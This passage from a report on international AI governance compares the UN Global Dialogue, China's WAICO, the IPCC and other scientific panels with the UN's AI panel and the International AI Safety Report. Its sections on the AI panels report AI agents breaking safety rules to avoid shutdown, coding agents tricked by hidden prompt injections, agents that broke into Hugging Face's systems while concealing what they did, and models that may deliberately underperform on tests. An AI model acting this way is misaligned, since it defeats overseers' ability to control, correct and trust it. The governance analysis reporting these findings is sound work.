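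Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, but these groups chose to take part and do not represent the public. The governments' ranking is easier to interpret, because most UN members have no frontier developers to regulate and much to gain from access.

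Governments themselves were divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, found that the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. The post concludes that universal access to AI is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments.

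The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary identifies four areas of emerging agreement: AI has large benefits that governments must weigh against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these points, and none of them commits anyone to act. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026), and these make up most of what this kind of forum might settle.

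The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. A July 2025 draft of the UN text was more ambitious and called for negotiations on a declaration. Only governments will negotiate the understandings, so capacity-building will probably be near the top of the list of priorities. Other participants already doubt their influence. At a Geneva event described by the Global Network Initiative, they complained that UN processes do not show how outside contributions affect the outcome.

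### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

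The treaty covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. But neither the broadcaster nor the ministry names the organs, gives the voting rules, explains who will pay or states how many ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. Those terms would show whether China, as founder and host, has more say than other members.

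According to CCTV News, WAICO plans to provide training, joint research and policy exchange for developing countries, match countries' needs with what others can supply, and support the UN's role. CCTV News also reports that members remain free to work with third parties and will face no unnecessary constraints on their own AI development. WAICO therefore looks much more like the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues imagined than like a regulator.

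Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it into operation.

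### Fifteen AI bodies compared

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to locate the new body among its rivals. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded fifteen institutions and documents from public sources. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all states. Formalisation gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Orientation comes from how strongly a founding text stresses certain principles, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

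orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Body or document | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO ethics recommendation | Open | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
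| UN Dialogue and panel | Open | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.33 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | 0.55 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| GPAI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD principles | Capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
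| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. They find that none of the eight Western-led entries made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did.

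The exact scores deserve less trust than the overall pattern. The study reports no check on whether a second team of coders would agree, and it acknowledges that the researchers chose the two axes in advance, that WAICO's scores rest on stated intentions and that fifteen cases are a small sample of more than a hundred. The formula also counts three principles as positive and two as negative, so a text that endorsed all five equally would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's +1.0 may reflect only this imbalance.

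The coding dates from June 2026, before the treaty. WAICO now has a charter, a membership and, if the Chinese reports are right, decision-making rules, which would raise its formalisation score to at least 3. The study predicted that members would come mainly from developing countries, and they have. It also predicted that there would be no political condition for entry, and the Chinese announcements mention none. Finally, it predicted little overlap with GPAI. At least two of the 38 signatories, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both, which is a small share, but some governments evidently see no need to choose between the two bodies.

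### Open to all or a club

One argument for open membership is that AI crosses borders easily. If only a limited group of states adopts a rule on training, developers can build data centres outside those states, and anyone can run a model once its weights are public. States are also more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. The drawback is weak agreements. NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) defends the Dialogue but concedes that its universality makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

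Advocates of clubs can reply that most UN members have no frontier AI to regulate. Two countries hold about nine-tenths of the computing power the panel counted, and a few others control the chip supply. A small group can meet at short notice and share sensitive information that no government would give to all 193 UN members. It can also include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member. Taiwan has endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, through a separate statement.

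A club of like-minded states would exclude China, and with it the developers of the best open-weight models. Its members could agree on tests and share research, but they could not limit a race with China. A club of leading states would need both the United States and China as members, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group included both the United States and the Soviet Union. This second club seems much more useful for setting rules on frontier training, though it is also much harder to assemble.

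The IAEA combines an open assembly with a small board on which the leading states are guaranteed seats. The ozone treaty was also open to all, but it took effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals had ratified it, so that early joiners did not act alone.

Computing power is too concentrated for an AI treaty to copy those numbers. The United States has about 75% of the total, so it would meet a two-thirds threshold without any of its rivals. All countries except China together hold about 85%, so only a threshold above that would guarantee that both the United States and China joined. Either country could then stop the treaty from taking effect by staying out. Tacit acceptance has the same problem. If objectors with half the world's computing power could block an amendment, the United States could block any amendment by itself.

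## Scientific panels in climate, biodiversity and ozone governance

Governments that disagree about a rule often disagree about the facts behind it, so many regimes have a scientific panel. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988 and has 195 governments as members. Scientists write its reports without pay, while governments choose the topics and approve the wording of the summaries.

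### One assessment from outline to approval

In each cycle, three IPCC working groups report on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and how to adapt to them, and on mitigation (cutting emissions). A shorter synthesis follows. The last completed cycle, the sixth, ran from 2015 to 2023. Its physical science report went through six steps, under procedures that the IPCC (2013) had laid down:

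1. Experts met in May 2017 to draft outlines for the three main reports. Governments negotiated and approved the outlines in September.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominated authors by 27 October 2017. The working group's bureau, a small committee elected by governments, made its choice in January 2018. It had to balance scientific views, regions and sexes, and mix newcomers with veterans.
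3. Expert reviewers commented on a first draft in spring 2019. Anyone could register as a reviewer by declaring their expertise.
4. Experts and governments reviewed a second draft in spring 2020, along with a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Authors had to answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and review editors checked that they had considered the comments properly.
5. Governments sent written comments on the final draft of the summary in May and June 2021.
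6. Government delegates then spent two weeks going through the summary line by line, online because of the pandemic. The IPCC published the report on 9 August 2021.

Governments "accept" the chapters rather than approve them, which means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed on each sentence.

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on the sixth assessment:

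| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 234 | 270 | 278 | Smaller team, largely from the other three |
| Comments on first draft | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 | No separate round |
| Comments on second draft | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 | 6,841 |
| Final government comments | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 | None counted |
| Approximate pages | 2,409 | 3,068 | 2,042 | 186 |
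| Published | August 2021 | February 2022 | April 2022 | March 2023 |

The page counts are from *AR6 Quantification* (2025) by TIB, a German technical library. With three special reports from the same cycle, the total is about 10,000 pages and eight million words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take 67 days. Governments fight over the summaries because hardly any minister reads more than those.

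The sixth cycle was cheap for its size, costing the IPCC's trust fund a little under 50 million Swiss francs by a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that six ordinary years each cost 6.9 million, as 2025 did, and that two pandemic years each cost 3 million, which is about what the IPCC (2026) expects a year of purely online meetings to cost. It leaves out the authors' unpaid time and the support offices that host governments fund.

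IPCC authors' workload is growing quickly. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the number of climate publications rose by more than 500% between the fourth and sixth assessments and review comments rose by more than 260%, while author teams grew far less.

### What "likely" means

IPCC authors have to use standard terms to state how sure they are of their findings. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues defined the terms in a 2010 guidance note, which authors followed in the fifth and sixth assessments.

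The first scale is for confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They then use their collective judgement, rather than a formula, to rate their overall confidence from very low to very high.

The second scale describes the probability of an outcome. Authors normally use it only if they have high confidence in the evidence and can estimate a probability.

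| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Fixed terms for likelihood let readers follow a judgement from one assessment to the next. In 2001 IPCC authors thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 they found it "extremely likely" that humans were the main cause. In 2021 they dropped the scale for this question and called human influence on warming unequivocal.

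David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", on members of the public in 24 countries. They reported in 2014 that people understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meanings.

A more serious problem is how to describe a disaster that scientists understand poorly. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres if ice sheets broke up quickly. A hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", when it means that the evidence is weak. Any panel that assesses possible catastrophes with little research to draw on will have the same problem.

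### The figures that governments removed in April 2014

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's report on mitigation. Figures in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China and Brazil. By 2010 this group emitted almost as much as the high-income countries.

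Several developing countries objected to figures in the summary that grouped countries by income. The 1992 climate convention puts most of the duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of developed countries, and governments were about to negotiate a new agreement, due in Paris in 2015. If every government approved a summary with these groupings, it could have been used to argue for giving middle-income countries new duties. Delegates could not agree on a compromise, so they removed the figures from the summary. The figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

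The authors attend these sessions and judge whether proposed changes are consistent with the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the IPCC that draws on interviews, explains that this limits what governments can rewrite, although sentences still become vaguer or disappear. Governments can therefore often delete accurate statements, even though they can rarely insert false ones. Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained after the Berlin session that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on the subject. He suggested renaming the document a summary *by* policymakers.

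The objections have some merit. The choice of categories affects who appears responsible, because the same data look different when presented as total emissions, emissions per person or cumulative emissions since 1850. Developing countries also have less influence over drafting. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. The approval session is other governments' last chance to challenge how these authors frame the problem.

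In return for this interference, the IPCC gets governments to endorse its findings. A government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments including Saudi Arabia's recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting global emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, a figure from a summary they had already approved.

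Governments that approve a report's summary may still refuse to endorse the report. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary. They challenged the report's standing without disputing its individual findings.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

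Governments also control the timetable. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends at the climate conference in late 2028. Governments have failed at six sessions in a row since January 2024 to agree on whether the seventh assessment's three main reports should all be ready by then, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa.

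Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists two that would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028 and two that would finish in February or July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the earlier timetables would deliver only the physical science report in time for it. The other two reports could still inform the final conference.

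Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Their stated reasons include scientific rigour, the burden of reviewing drafts and wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that favours the earlier dates, suspects other motives and notes that countries with fossil fuel interests tried to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the first stocktake.

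The argument about participation has some substance. More than 30 African countries warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would keep them out of an online session in December, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to take part. However, the least developed countries and small island states, which also have few staff to review drafts, want the earlier dates. Antigua and Barbuda even proposed finishing by April 2028.

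The dispute has spread to the budget, because some governments objected to spending plans that implied a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Early on 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a partial budget and put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

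The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, countries that want a later date may have secured one without persuading any others.

The IPCC is also under financial strain. All contributions are voluntary, and in 2025 they came to 3.8 million francs, little more than half of what the IPCC spent. Its reserves fell from 25 million francs in January 2024 to 14.7 million in January 2026. The IPCC calculates that they would run out by the end of 2028 if contributions stayed at the 2025 level and spending went as planned. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes the decline partly to the loss of American funding. President Trump's order to leave the climate convention also covered the IPCC.

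### The biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, borrows much of the IPCC's procedure. Governments agree on the scope of each assessment, experts write it in successive drafts, and governments approve the summary line by line. The main difference is that IPBES produces assessments of separate topics, such as pollinators or invasive species. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, each takes about three years, while a full IPCC cycle takes six or seven.

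Assessments of narrower topics can bring results sooner. IPBES finished its first assessment, on pollinators, in February 2016. By the end of that year, the Netherlands and a group of other countries had formed a coalition to protect pollinators.

IPBES also tries harder to represent different regions and kinds of knowledge. The expert panel that oversees its scientific work has five members from each of the five UN regions. Authors must consider the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, much of which never appears in journals, and they hold workshops with these groups to gather and check it. This broadens the evidence, but outside reviewers cannot look up what was said in a workshop as easily as they can a published paper.

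The 2019 global assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) estimated that around a million species face extinction, many within decades. It drew on about 15,000 sources and had 145 authors, with help from 310 contributors. Governments cited the assessment in the global biodiversity framework they adopted in Montreal in 2022. The framework relies on national plans and has no penalties, so agreement on the science did not lead governments to accept strict obligations.

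### The ozone treaty's panels

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties must review their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using the latest evidence. Three panels supply this evidence. One covers the atmosphere, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses whether there are working substitutes that users can afford, which is the question that matters most to industry.

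The panels publish their findings without asking governments to approve them line by line. Governments decide what to do about the findings, and they often send the technology panel specific questions, such as how much money developing countries will need for the next three years of phase-outs.

The original 1987 treaty required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1989 the panel's forerunner concluded that a cut of at least 95% by 2000 was technically feasible. The next year, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. They wanted stronger controls because of new evidence of ozone loss, and the technical assessment showed them that such controls were practical.

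The panel also advises on exemptions. Rich countries stopped producing halons, a group of gases used in fire extinguishers, at the start of 1994, but governments could ask to continue production for essential uses. The panel advised that existing stocks would be enough, and the parties granted no exemptions for that year. A later adjustment to the ozone controls could also build on what the panel had learned about substitutes.

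Companies hold most of this knowledge, so many of the panel's experts work for firms that make or use the chemicals. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this worked better than one might expect. Firms sent good engineers because they could learn about substitutes on the committees, and experts from competing firms could tell when someone exaggerated the difficulties.

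It worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide used for fumigating soil. Rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to about 37% of its 1991 consumption, and smaller ones for another decade. Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), argues that the economic test let American strawberry growers put their profits ahead of the ozone layer. Engineers can test whether a substitute kills pests, but whether a farmer can afford it depends on prices, foreign competitors and how much loss one considers acceptable. Growers also supplied much of the evidence about their own costs.

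### When assessments influence policy

Most scientific assessments have little direct effect on policy. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared cases from acid rain to water management to find out why some do better. They concluded that an assessment tends to have influence when its intended users see it as:

- credible, meaning that they believe the evidence and the people who assessed it;
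- relevant (the researchers' word is "salient"), meaning that it addresses a decision they face, in time for them to use it;
- legitimate, meaning that they think the process was fair and took their interests and knowledge seriously.

A scientific assessment can be sound but come too late to influence policy. The United States spent about half a billion dollars in the 1980s on a ten-year scientific programme on acid rain. Much of the science was good, but the final reports came too late to have much influence on the 1990 law that cut the pollution. Supporters of the earlier IPCC timetable fear that the panel's reports will also come too late to influence decisions in 2028.

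Developing countries questioned the legitimacy of the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990. Few of its authors came from those countries, whose governments suspected that rich countries would use it to limit their growth. They insisted that the UN General Assembly, where they had a majority, oversee the climate treaty talks instead of the IPCC. The IPCC later recruited many more authors from developing countries. According to the IPCC, these countries and the former communist economies supplied 41% of the physical science team for the sixth assessment.

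Improving one quality can damage another. Line-by-line approval gives governments a reason to regard the result as legitimate, but in Berlin it removed information that many policymakers would have found relevant. Industry experts make the ozone assessments more relevant but may make them less credible. Mitchell and colleagues think that long-running contact between scientists and users can improve all three qualities together. The political scientist Peter Haas drew a nearly opposite lesson in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), arguing that scientists have most influence when they first agree among themselves, away from political control.

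The ozone panels support Haas's view of government approval, since they work without it and have influenced rules more than the IPCC has. They also fit Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because their experts work closely with industry and answer governments' questions every year. But phasing out CFCs was much easier than phasing out fossil fuels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in influence is due to the panels' design. Both accounts also rely mainly on case studies, and researchers who already know that an assessment succeeded may more readily describe it as credible and fair.

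## Scientific panels for AI

AI has two international scientific assessments: the reports of the UN's scientific panel, and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. Governments help choose the people who write or advise on them but do not approve the text. In this respect, both resemble the ozone panels more than the IPCC.

### How the UN panel works

UN member states promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly created it in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and does no research of its own. Its mandate excludes military AI. It must give governments one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

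The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after a search that, according to Tanner and colleagues, covered 140 countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

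The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to the United Nations' transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures through May. They met once in person and more than 60 times online. The report is 58 pages long and has 386 references. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, so the report had no review comparable to the IPCC's multiple rounds.

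### What the panel found

The panel's main conclusion is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The United Nations report also contains these findings:

- Nobody can guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Attackers who hid commands in documents and code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts.
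- Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 such models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.
- Benefits depend on how people use the technology. In an experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved scores in maths practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. But the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did poorly when researchers tested them later.
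- AI works badly in most languages. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

The panel also lists questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI destroys jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel is also unsure how much AI helps would-be bioterrorists, and whether any of the more than 40 types of AI governance instrument work in practice.

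All this leaves policymakers with what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk being too late.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. In his view, scientists should establish what is true, and governments should use the Global Dialogue to decide what people want. He said that people who had seen the disputes over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep the two tasks separate. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

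Another reporter objected that the IPCC's decades of neutral description had not solved climate change. Bengio replied that scientists can still argue for policies outside their panel work, as both co-chairs do. That is reasonable, but a government that dislikes one of the panel's findings can cite a co-chair's campaigning as a reason to distrust it.

The panel does not strictly follow its own rule either. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also describe moving from content moderation to regulating the design of whole systems as "the most urgent governance shift required". These are effectively recommendations, although the panel has avoided the more divisive question of new international institutions.

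### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

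The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

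The panel issued the brief faster than a body with a six-year cycle could have, but it accepted less checking to do so. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The language of the press release is also much more dramatic than one would expect from the IPCC, including a statement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The panel plans further briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

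### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an AI summit. Two short "Key Updates", one on capabilities and the other on safeguards, came out in October and November 2025.

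Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Australia's adviser, for example, was a research director at its national science agency. The advisers comment on drafts, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. Like the UN panel, these experts make no specific policy recommendations.

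| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Writers | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
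| Latest full report | July 2026: 58 pages, 386 references | February 2026: 220 pages, 1,451 references |
| Between reports | Thematic briefs | Key Updates |

The length and references of the second edition come from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The Safety Report and the UN panel work at about the same speed, each producing a main report roughly once a year and something shorter in between. The Safety Report covers a narrower subject in more depth. The UN panel has a wider reach, because all 193 member states receive its findings and had a vote on its members. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) assessed the preliminary report favourably, and the state news agency carried the report's warnings about catastrophic harm. The main weakness of both is limited support from the United States,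 which voted against the UN panel's membership and, unlike China, nominated no adviser for the second Safety Report.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants saw international forums converging on the same list of AI risks, partly because the UN panel's report and the Safety Report agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio leads both groups and the UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma.

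### Evidence that companies hold

AI researchers outside the leading companies usually cannot see how a frontier model was trained, what it did in internal tests or how customers use it, whereas climate scientists can launch their own satellites and compare their own models. The panel says that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. As a result, it says, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

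Neither panel has any right to company data. The UN panel had to rely on public information, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it did not explain how it corrected for developers' interest in the results. In its account of AI's hacking abilities, for example, the panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It mainly cites two publications by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. These publications may well be accurate, and a discovered flaw is easier to check than most claims about AI. But an outsider cannot learn from them how often the model failed or what Anthropic chose to leave out.

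There are several proposals for better access:

- Ressa suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access to data on how people use AI, in a form that protects privacy. They could then measure economic effects that they now have to forecast.
- The panel notes that trusted evaluators would need deeper access to closed models to use some of the most promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty.
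- Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the evidence that outsiders submit, and to explain how it weighs evidence from interested parties.

The EU already has something close to a right of access. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the European Commission to demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model if the experts need it for their work. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. No regulator could do the same for the UN panel. Governments could share what they learn from their own testing, but most developers are American, and the US government opposed the panel in its present form.

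Companies might also share more with a panel that included their own staff, as chemical firms did with the ozone panels. But experts from rival AI companies would be less likely to correct each other if they shared an interest, such as playing down a risk that might lead to regulation.

### Results that age within months

The text of the first Safety Report was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about o3 to the front of the report before publication.

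The UN panel has also struggled to keep up with events. By November, METR estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, already faster than the panel's range of four to seven months. In June, after the panel's data ended, the US government forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Reporters asked about the shutdown at the report's launch, but the report did not cover it.

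Briefs and Key Updates help with events like these, and so would a proposal that Julia Morse and two colleagues made while governments were negotiating the panel's design. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), they recommended working-group reports every six months and special reports on urgent topics. The groups would publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them, and final versions after consulting a wider committee of experts.

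Publishing more often cannot help when the underlying research is slow. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, so they describe people using models that are already obsolete, and even a monthly report would have to rely on these studies. For such questions, the panel can only say how old the evidence is and in which direction it is probably wrong. It does this for one set of results on AI's ability to do AI research, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since.

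### Few agreed measurements

AI researchers have no agreed measure equivalent to temperature in climate science. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standardised tests, and the panel describes several ways these fail. A model may have memorised the answers during training. A test may become so easy that it cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and might deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. It is also hard to predict from tests of a model alone how it will behave once a company has connected it to tools, other agents and real users.

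The panel responded by using several measures together. One combines about 40 benchmarks into a single index, and another is METR's time horizon. Both show progress speeding up. This agreement is useful support, but combining benchmarks does not remove flaws they share. The panel favours tests in which models carry out realistic tasks, monitoring of models after release, and databases of incidents. It notes that realistic tests cost more to build than a quiz and that few organisations have paid for them.

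Measurement is no better outside computer science. Companies have no common standard for reporting AI's use of energy and water. Forecasts of AI's economic effects range from under 1% more productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The panel's report cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement about these effects remained when experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. Bengio told reporters nearly the opposite, that economists typically disagree because they imagine different futures for AI.

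Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to adopt defined terms for confidence and uncertainty. The panel now uses words such as "may" and "likely" without defining them. Probabilities would often be guesswork in this field, but the IPCC's confidence scale does not require them, and the panel could start using that scale in its next report.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

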